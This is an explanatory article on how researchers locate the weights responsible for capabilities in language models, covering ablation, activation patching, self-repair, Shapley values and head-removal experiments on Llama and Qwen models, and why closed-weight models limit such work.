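# Which weights of a language model are responsible for which capabilities, and why this is hard to find out for closed models

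## Weights, capabilities and access: the background

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its predictions depend on a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts all of these numbers little by little until the model's predictions fit a vast body of text, so nobody sets them by hand. The trained model uses the same weights to add numbers, write a Python function, name the capital of Peru and find a rhyme.

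In ordinary software, a programmer can point to the lines of code that do long division. A language model has no such lines, and its developer does not know in advance which of its billions of weights matter for division and which for rhyme. This raises the question of where in the weights a given capability lies, if it is confined to a limited part of them. The companies behind many of the most capable models do not let the public see the weights, which limits who can find out.

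### Weights and activations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Most weights are stored in matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). When the model runs, it turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and puts it through a series of matrix multiplications. The intermediate results are called activations. In the simplest step, $y = Wx$, the matrix $W$ holds weights, which stay the same for every prompt, while $x$ and $y$ are activations, which change with the prompt.

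A language model uses the same weights for every task for two reasons. Training has one objective for all text, predicting the next token, so a page of code and a page of recipes both change the same weights. And a dense model uses every weight in every layer to process every token. The activations, however, differ from task to task. If a certain kind of prompt produces activations close to zero in some part of the model, the weights there contribute little to the answer. Some weights may therefore matter more for some tasks than for others, but this is not guaranteed.

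Activations can be misleading evidence of which weights are responsible for a capability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a part of the model may look decisive while the model runs because it gathers or amplifies a signal that weights in earlier parts produce.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers or close relatives of the transformer, a design from 2017. Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model of about eight billion weights that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because researchers use it often and Meta has published its dimensions. It has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads, according to Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

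For every token position the model maintains a vector of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream. Each layer changes the stream by adding to it twice. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, layer $l$ computes

$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z_{l-1}))$$

$$Z_l = Z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z'_l))$$

Here $Z_{l-1}$ is the stream after the previous layer, Norm rescales it, Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and MLP is the output of its feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

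Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position. It also computes a key vector and a value vector from the stream at each position up to and including the current one. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A final matrix converts that average into 4,096 numbers, which the head adds to the stream.

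The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives the formula for models built like Llama:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{down}\,[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}x) \odot W_{up}x]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and SiLU is a fixed function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into nearly zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the square brackets contain 14,336 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. A neuron's two sets of incoming weights determine how large its activation is for a given input, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the stream when that activation is large.

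From the published dimensions one can work out how the weights in the layers divide among these parts.

| Part of Llama 3.1 8B | Number in the model | Weights in each | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head (query and output weights) | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1.07 billion |
| Key and value weights, one set for every four heads | 256 | 1,048,576 | 0.27 billion |
| Feed-forward neuron | 458,752 | 12,288 | 5.64 billion |

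About four fifths of the weights in the layers therefore belong to neurons. Most of the model's remaining billion weights are in the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back.

The second row of the table raises the question of which weights belong to a head. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has only eight sets of key and value weights, and four heads share each set, which is called grouped-query attention. Sun and colleagues count only the query and output weights as a head's own. This convention is reasonable, but "the weights of this head" would mean something slightly different under another one.

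Each head and each neuron adds a separate term to a sum, so a researcher can set one term to zero and still run the rest of the calculation. The parts still depend on one another, however. Layer 20 computes its contribution from a stream that already contains the output of layers 1 to 19, so a change in an early layer alters the input of every later one.

Some models are not dense. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, describes one of them, DeepSeek-V3, which replaces the feed-forward block in most of its 61 layers with a mixture of experts. Each of these layers contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token, so each step uses only a fraction of the weights. The router is trained together with the rest of the model, and ordinarily nobody assigns the experts subjects such as chemistry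 or French. Researchers therefore have to investigate what each expert specialises in, if anything.

### Capabilities, facts and tendencies

A capability is a kind of task that a model can do across many different inputs. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, use the word for behaviour that does not rely solely on factual knowledge or memorisation. A model could in principle store a single fact, such as that Lima is the capital of Peru, as one association. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a model that adds them reliably has to get many pairs right that never occurred in its training text. The word "solely" matters because a model may well recall that seven times eight is 56 and use that fact in a longer calculation, which makes a test of arithmetic partly a test of memory.

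A tendency is what a model usually does, as opposed to what it can do. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a poison may still be able to explain it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that further training rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a little more training on a relevant task restores the capability that seemed lost. This can mislead anyone who looks for a capability in the weights, because the weights that produce a refusal need not be the ones used for the chemistry, yet a change to either can alter the answer in the same way. Researchers do not always observe the distinction. Bair and colleagues list swearing as a capability alongside mathematics and programming, although a model that stops swearing may still be able to swear.

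Researchers measure a capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. The usual score is accuracy, the fraction of questions that the model gets right. Three benchmarks recur in this field:

- GSM8K consists of school-level word problems in arithmetic, each with a number as its answer.
- HumanEval consists of 164 short programming tasks in Python, and a solution counts if it passes a set of automatic tests.
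- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, with four options each, so that guessing yields about 25 per cent.

Researchers use GSM8K as a proxy for mathematical ability and HumanEval as a proxy for coding ability. MMLU tests a mix of knowledge and reasoning. Bair and colleagues average MMLU scores with scores from three other tests to check that a model's general abilities are intact.

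A score measures a capability imperfectly, partly because of chance. On 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 50 per cent will score at least five points above or below that figure in over a third of tests. A model with sound arithmetic can also fail GSM8K because it misreads English or gives the answer in a form that the marking rule does not accept. Bair and colleagues guard against this by testing mathematics and programming on two datasets each.

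Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the most reliable way to test whether a model can produce grammatical text is to compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct sentence and a nearly identical faulty one. Asking the model which sentence is correct also tests its skill at answering questions about language, which favours larger and more heavily trained models.

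### Gradients and fine-tuning

The gradient tells a researcher how sensitive some chosen number is to each weight. The number is usually the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the next token, but it can be any quantity that the model computes. If $F$ is that quantity and $\theta_p$ is one weight, then for small changes $\Delta\theta_p$

$$\Delta F \approx \sum_p \Delta\theta_p \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p}$$

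Training computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of text, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. One backward pass through the model yields the derivatives for all eight billion weights at once. These derivatives approximate how the loss changes when a weight changes slightly, but setting a weight to zero may be a large change. A gradient therefore gives a quick first guess at which weights matter, which researchers have to confirm by changing those weights and measuring the effect.

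Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific body of text. Developers use it to turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The two models have the same architecture, so a researcher can subtract each old weight from the corresponding new one to see what fine-tuning changed. The difference includes every change fine-tuning made, so Sun and colleagues do not assume that it reflects only the capability they are interested in.

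### Open-weight, fully open and closed-weight models

All the operations described so far (setting a head's output to zero, computing a gradient, subtracting one set of weights from another) require the weights. Whether an outsider can perform them depends on what the developer has released.

An open-weight model is one whose complete weights anyone with the hardware can download and run. Michaelov and colleagues add that the release must include the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Examples include Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and the newer Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were both in the top 30 of a ranking by users' votes for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The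 OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* puts open-weight models at over half of all commercially available foundation models, based on data from April 2025.

A model with open weights is not necessarily open source. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "open source" only for models under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share them, and notes that people disagree about whether the training data and code must also be public. Developers seldom publish everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

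A fully open model comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In September 2026, the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released six such models, called K2 Horizon, the largest with 375 billion weights (CNA, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*). On 30 November 2026, the American research institute Ai2 added Olmicro to its Olmo family. Olmicro consists of five small models, each with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, and includes 1,707 checkpoints in total.

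With the training data, a researcher can check whether a model had already seen a test question and may therefore have recalled the answer. With the checkpoints, a researcher can see when in training a capability appears. Earlier research used Pythia, a fully open suite from 2023, for this purpose. But Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* notes that even the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, so researchers cannot use it to locate the capabilities that MMLU tests. Olmicro scores better, but only a fifth of its layers use full attention, so the account of attention heads given above does not cover the rest.

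A closed-weight model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's interface. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a trade blog's survey, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as closed. It also lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, although Alibaba publishes the weights of some other models. Developers withhold weights partly for commercial advantage and partly for safety. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, nobody can recall weights after their release, and users can undo the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning.

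In the strictest case, as Michaelov and colleagues define it, an outsider sends in text and gets text back from a hidden procedure, which may involve several language models and filters. Some interfaces reveal more, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider supplies its internal states. They conclude that research on internal mechanisms is impossible with closed models, and that even open weights are only sometimes enough, because some questions also require the training data or code. Only the developer's staff and others to whom the developer gives access can therefore look for a capability in a closed model's weights.

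## What it means for weights to be responsible for a capability

Suppose a researcher downloads a model, switches off one of its attention heads and finds that the model can no longer add. Saying that the head is responsible for addition could mean any of four things, which people often confuse. In this section, a "part" of a model may be a head, a neuron, a layer or any other set of weights.

- The part is necessary if the model loses the capability without it.
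- The part is sufficient if the model keeps the capability when the researcher neutralises everything else.
- The part is specific to the capability if its loss harms that capability and leaves the others intact.
- The part is a source if its own weights hold what the model learned about the task. A part that only passes on a signal from earlier layers is a relay.

The experiment with the head is evidence of necessity but not of the other three claims. Even the evidence of necessity depends on what "switching off" means.

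### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest method is zero ablation, which sets the part's output to zero. For a head or a neuron, setting its outgoing weights to zero has the same effect. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) points out that activations are rarely zero, so zeroing them can give later layers an input unlike anything they normally receive. If accuracy then falls, the cause may be this unusual input rather than the loss of what the part contributes.

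Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts. This removes the output's information about the particular prompt but keeps its typical size. The average can still be a value that never occurs in practice. For example, a neuron whose activation is always either 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5.

Activation patching replaces the activation of one part of a model with that part's activation from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the part's activation on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the same part's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the part carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Because both prompts are English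 sentences about the location of a building, the patch hardly disturbs whatever the part does for English or grammar, whereas zeroing the activation would remove that too.

Patching can go in two directions. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary for a behaviour by replacing it, in a run that shows the behaviour, with the activation from a prompt that doesn't, and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient by copying it from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, and checking whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

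These interventions can differ a great deal in strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place them on one scale. They study how models judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ only in the point at issue. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then overwriting the activation with a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

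$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes all information about which statement the model read, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. A researcher could describe any of three experiments as "ablating the neuron", though each gives a different dose. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Patching from the false statement gives −1. Zero ablation gives −2, which pushes the model further towards "false" than a false statement would. If the neuron's average over some dataset is 4.5, mean ablation gives 0.25, which leaves a quarter of the signal in place.

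### Two parts and one capability

Even a clean intervention can mislead if the researcher removes only one part at a time. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of a set of sums right, but 10 per cent when parts A and B are both switched off. Two quite different arrangements could produce this result.

| Parts switched on | Accuracy if either part suffices | Accuracy if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
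| A and B | 90% | 90% |
| A only | 90% | 10% |
| B only | 90% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

If either part A or part B is enough for a capability, removing only one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that both are irrelevant. If the model needs both, removing either one lowers the score by 80 points. The two losses then add up to 160 points, although the score could only fall by 80.

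Heimersheim and Nanda treat the two arrangements as an OR gate and an AND gate. In the OR case, starting with both parts off and restoring either one raises accuracy to 90 per cent, so this method, called denoising, finds both parts. Noising, which starts with both parts on and turns one off, finds neither. In the AND case, restoring one part does not raise accuracy, so only noising finds both.

One might hope to avoid the choice by averaging over all combinations. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this. It is a part's average contribution over every order in which one could switch the parts on. With $v(S)$ for the accuracy when only the parts in $S$ are on, the value for A is

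$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A,B) - v(B)]$$

Each part gets 40 points if either is enough on its own (half of 80 plus half of 0) and also if the model needs both (half of 0 plus half of 80), so the score doesn't distinguish between these opposite structures.

The Shapley value is still a reasonable way to divide credit. As Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, explain, it gives interchangeable parts equal shares and a part that contributes nothing a share of zero, and the shares add up to the whole. What it leaves out is the interaction between the parts, which needs a number of its own:

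$$I_{AB} = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$$

This comes to −80 if either part suffices, a sign of redundancy, and +80 if both are required. Researchers have to sample because $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations, too many to test in a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings even for a network of 19 neurons.

### Backup parts

Real models also contain redundancy, and sometimes a backup component does little until the main one fails. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes these cases with two terms from the philosophy of causation. In overdetermination, several causes act and each would have been enough on its own. In preemption, one cause acts and prevents another that would have produced the same effect.

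The best-documented example is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help write the name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one. This margin is 2.57 in the intact model, and removing all three name movers changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

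Gong and colleagues prove that the usual measurements of each head in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head. They instead measure each head's importance with and without the name movers, and rank the heads by the increase when the name movers are removed. This ranking scores 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that uses only the intact model scores 0.665. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 whose removal was most similar to that of the name movers in damage and depth. Removing those sets instead gave a score of about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

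Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported it for whole attention layers, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, reported it for single heads on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda found that it is partial, varies from token to token and sometimes overcorrects. They attributed perhaps 30 per cent of it to the normalisation step. Removing a head tends to shrink the vector in the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up what remains. They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

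Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that the parts that seem to help after an ablation were already counteracting the removed part, rather than switching on in response. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always cancels 70% of whatever the head adds. Removing the head also removes the neuron's 0.7 reduction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In four models with seven to nine billion weights, 68 of the 81 units they tested responded roughly in proportion to the strength of the signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it. However, they had chosen these units for their links to words like "true" and "false", and tested them on one task.

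*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) partly supports this view. As the researchers removed ten heads one by one from Pythia-410M, a standing suppression faded almost to nothing, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect. The response of the backup heads also grew, and cutting only the direct path from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce that response. Release of an existing opposition probably explains part of self-repair, but it may not explain all of it.

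Ablating the head gives 0.3 under either explanation, but the dispute affects what "responsible" means. If a later neuron always cancels 0.7 of the head's contribution, then 0.3 is a fair measure of the head's net effect in the intact model. If a dormant backup became active after the ablation, the head was contributing the full amount in the intact model, and 0.3 understates its role.

### Parts that everything needs

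Part of a model can be necessary for a capability without being specifically responsible for it, because removing some parts breaks everything the model does. For example, a model without its first few layers will probably fail at arithmetic, but it will fail at grammar too.

A researcher who removes part of a model has to measure the effect on more than one capability, and even this can mislead. If removing a part harms arithmetic and spares grammar, arithmetic may simply be more fragile, so that damage almost anywhere would hurt it first. Neurologists look instead for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs task X and spares task Y, while damage to another does the reverse. This is better evidence, but Fakhar and Hilgetag warn that it still relies on removing one part at a time, so it can miss parts that back each other up.

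Whether language models have distinct machinery for grammar also depends on whether one compares the components that tasks use or what those components can do. Hanna and colleagues looked in five models for circuits, small subnetworks that can perform a task when the researcher ablates everything else. They studied five tasks concerned with the form of language, such as making verbs agree with subjects, and five concerned with its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. The circuits for form shared few components with the circuits for use, which would suggest separate machinery for form, except that the circuits for form also shared few components with one another. When Hanna and colleagues tried each circuit on the other tasks, however, the circuits for form did better on other tasks of form than on tasks of use.

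### Sources and relays

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising shows that the model needs both. But the head copies whatever the previous word is, and its weights contain nothing about prizes, so the association comes from the neuron.

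Denoising does not settle which part is responsible either. Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back "Prize", even if the head is still processing the wrong words, because the saved activation already includes the result of the head's processing. Restoring a third part that only amplified the neuron's output would also bring back "Prize".

To tell them apart, one has to move the weights and leave the activations to follow. Sun and colleagues do this with a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. They copy one part's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model, run it on the same prompt, and calculate how much of the difference between the two models this restores:

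$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with the tuned weights of } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

Here $c$ is the part and $F$ measures how closely an internal state of the model matches the state associated with following instructions. A part that only amplifies a signal should score near zero, since the base model produces little signal for it to amplify. Sun and colleagues report that the likely sources of instruction following are in early layers, that heads in the middle layers gather and route the signal, and that later parts turn it into text.

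The method finds only what differs between the two models. If the base model could already add, the weights responsible for addition may hardly have changed, and copying them would reveal nothing. A successful edit to the weights also doesn't prove that the edited weights are the source of the capability, because an edit in one place can override a signal from another.

### The microprocessor experiment

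Trying such tests on a system that is already understood can show how far they go wrong. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand the chip completely, and a simulation reproduces all 3,510 transistors that Jonas and Kording studied. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

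Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, stopped two in 200, and stopped exactly one in 186. (The published counts add up to one more than the total.) Each of those 186 transistors was necessary for one game and, judging from only three games, specific to it. By the logic of lesion studies, some of them are responsible for Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this result "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and one that only Donkey Kong needed at start-up may well be essential to the next game tested. "Specific to Donkey Kong" meant only that Space Invaders and Pitfall could start without that transistor. A lesion study can therefore report the effect of every lesion correctly and still mislabel what the parts do. In Science News's *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study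 the brain*, Jonas describes an "incredibly vast" gulf between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how it helps to compute.

The comparison with language models is not entirely fair. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of its program, which the simulator loads separately, so no transistor could have been the source of either game. A language model has no such separate program. Its weights hold both the general machinery and whatever training taught it about particular tasks. The measure was also crude. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that computers tend either to crash or to run, whereas damage to neurons is more likely to alter behaviour subtly. Language models are closer to brains in this respect, since their accuracy can fall gradually.

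The best reply to this objection comes from Jonas and Kording themselves. The games were poor tasks because each one uses many functions at once. They argue that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and they would have liked to control exactly which code it ran. Researchers who study language models have this control. They can compare "37 + 45 =" with "37 − 45 =", which differ in one symbol, whereas a question from GSM8K and one from HumanEval differ in almost everything. This answers much of the objection, though researchers still have to guess which functions to look for. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

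Fakhar and Hilgetag criticize removing only one element at a time. Their network of 19 neurons plays Space Invaders, with an average score of 337 against 148 for random moves. Removing neuron 0 made little difference, but cutting its connection to itself did more harm than any other single cut. Neuron 0 represents "no action", and the connection suppresses it. If only the connection is cut, neuron 0 overrides the other neurons and the player freezes, which can't happen when the whole neuron is removed. Fakhar and Hilgetag found this by removing combinations of elements, and neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of all.

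*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) counts weights as unimportant for a given input only if removing any combination of them leaves the output unchanged. Neuron 0's connections would fail this test, because removing just one of them changes the output, even though removing all of them does not.

### What a localisation claim should state

No single intervention can establish all four claims. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes strong evidence as a pattern: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples that played no role in the search. A researcher who says that certain weights are responsible for a capability should state at least:

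- the part, including which weights count as belonging to it. It need not be a neuron or a head, since a model can spread one feature over many neurons (superposition).
- the capability, with the prompts that stand for it and some that the researcher kept back for testing.
- the intervention: what replaced the part's output or weights, whether the researcher removed parts singly or together, and which of the four claims the result supports.
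- the control: what the same intervention does to other capabilities, and what happens when the researcher applies it to other parts of similar size and depth.

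## Finding a capability by removing parts of the model

Researchers first removed attention heads from trained models because the models seemed to have more heads than they needed. *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) cites two papers from 2019, by Michel, Levy and Neubig and by Voita and colleagues. Both found that pruning (permanently deleting) many heads after training had little effect on a model's overall performance. Another paper from that year found that heads in the same layer of BERT, an early transformer, often attend to text in much the same way, which would explain why removing some of them has little effect.

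However, because overall performance is an average, it may barely change when researchers remove a head that matters a great deal for one task. Later researchers therefore removed heads to see which capability got worse.

### Switching off random sets of heads

Bair and colleagues searched six Llama and Qwen models, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, for the attention heads that mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming depend on. The obvious procedure is to switch off each head in turn, rerun the test, select the head whose removal does the most damage, and repeat the search with that head off. Finding five heads this way in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations. Testing each head once and selecting the five whose removal does the most damage takes 1,024.

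Bair and colleagues reduce this to about 100 with compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique that recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements if most of the numbers are zero. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, the steps are as follows.

1. Pick 2 per cent of the heads at random, about 20 of them, and set their outputs to zero.
2. Run the model on 100 questions from GSM8K and record its accuracy.
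3. Repeat this 100 times with different sets, chosen so that each head is off about equally often.
4. Estimate from the 100 accuracies how much each of the 1,024 heads contributes.

The last step is a regression. Let $y$ be the list of accuracies and $\Phi$ a table with one row per run and one column per head, with a 1 wherever a head was off. If $x_j$ is the effect of removing head $j$, and effects simply add up, then $y \approx \beta_0 + \Phi x$, where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model. With 100 equations and 1,024 unknowns, infinitely many lists of effects fit the data. The Lasso, a standard form of regression, picks one in which most effects are zero:

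$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here $M$ is the number of runs. The first term measures how badly the estimated effects fit the recorded accuracies. The second is the sum of the absolute values of all effects, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ (here 0.01). It penalizes every non-zero effect, so a head gets one only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty. The five heads with the most negative effects are the candidates.

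This method works only if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. Backup heads, described in the previous section, violate the second condition. With 2 per cent of heads off at a time, a given pair is off together in about one run out of 2,500, so 100 runs will almost never reveal that two heads can replace each other. The method finds heads whose removal does damage by itself. This may be enough for mathematics. ProxySPEX, which needs more computation but does estimate interactions, found five heads in layers 14 to 16 whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points, and the simpler method achieved a drop of 41.1 points with 300 runs.

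The method also saves less computation than it seems to. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs with 1, 2 and 5 per cent of the heads switched off, and keeping whichever setting finds the most damaging heads. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, which is more than testing each head once, though someone who already knows good settings needs far fewer.

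### What the models lose

The table shows the six models' scores on GSM8K and MBPP before and after Bair and colleagues removed the five heads found for each capability. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks similar to HumanEval.

| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, five heads removed | MBPP, intact | MBPP, five heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 37.8 | 58.4 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 24.8 | 46.2 | 35.8 |
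| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 10.1 | 32.2 | 25.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | 22.5 | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | 22.1 | 37.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 4.6 |

On average over several searches, the GSM8K score fell by 40.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 60.5 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The mean score on four general tests (MMLU, two tests of common sense and science, and one of reading) fell by about 1 point in both models.

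Several checks support the result for mathematics. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 6 points on GSM8K, with a large spread, and by under 3 on every other test. Mean ablation of the five mathematics heads, instead of zero ablation, still lowered accuracy by 36.3 points. The heads found with GSM8K also matter for more than that dataset's wording, since removing them lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on Arithmetic, a separate test of bare sums.

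The evidence is weaker for programming. The programming score fell by only 11.7 points on Llama 3.1 8B. It fell by 34.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B, but the score on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, also fell, from 80.4 to 71.3, a drop that is less visible in the average over the four general tests. All four are multiple-choice, whereas a programming task requires the model to write an answer. A head needed for any long, orderly answer could therefore be mistaken for a programming head. This objection does not apply to the mathematics heads because Arithmetic is also multiple-choice.

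Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, but their figures can also be read differently. Llama 3.1 8B lost more points on GSM8K than Llama 3.2 1B, but it started with a higher score. As a share of the original score, the 8B model lost 52 per cent, the 3B model 62 per cent and the 1B model 69 per cent. Among the Qwen models, the middle-sized one lost most. Six models of this size are not enough to establish a trend, let alone one that extends to the largest models in use.

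### Two heads and some noise

When attention heads are removed from Llama 3.1 8B, most of the damage to its mathematics comes from losing two of them, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16. Removing only these two lowers the GSM8K score by about 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had already studied both heads in 2024 and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

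This suggests that the two heads move the numbers to the position where later parts of the model work out the answer. A model can't add numbers it can't retrieve, but that doesn't show that these heads contain what the model learned about addition. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads they had found and switched off most of the others, the models did poorly, so the heads are necessary for the capability but not sufficient.

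The other three heads in each set of five are much less certain. Bair and colleagues ranked the heads by testing each one once, then checked how much of that ranking 100 random runs would recover. On average, the random runs found half of the top two heads, a third of the top five and a fifth of the top ten. With 300 runs, the figures rose to 67, 53 and 27 per cent. They also published the five heads that each of four search procedures chose in Llama 3.1 8B. All four procedures chose the two heads just described for GSM8K, but they agreed on only one head each for programming, swearing and rhyming. We would expect agreement this low if one or two heads mattered and the procedures filled the remaining places almost at random.

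Even a single head is not always the natural unit for locating a capability. In Llama 3.2 1B, three of the five heads found with Arithmetic share one set of key and value weights, and Bair and colleagues suggest that the capability may depend on those shared weights.

### Heads that every task needs

Some heads turn up no matter which capability is being searched for. Bair and colleagues, who call these universal heads, found them in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, always in the first two layers. Removing just one, head 29 in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, lowers the GSM8K score from 78.5 to about 1, both programming scores to zero, and the general average by 37.9 points.

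Without this head, the model often repeats one sentence of its working on GSM8K. On MBPP, it writes a function that checks whether a number is prime, whichever Python function it is asked for. The head therefore seems to support coherent output in general. Another universal head, in the first layer, attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. Bair and colleagues suspect that it helps to create an "attention sink", a place where other heads can direct unneeded attention.

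Bair and colleagues remove universal heads from their lists before they measure side effects, so the small losses on general tests partly reflect that removal. The model without head 29 still scored as well as before on swearing and rhyming, although it could barely answer anything else. These two capabilities may not need the head, but the swearing test has only 12 prompts and counts swear words, so it may be too lenient to detect that the rest of the text is incoherent.

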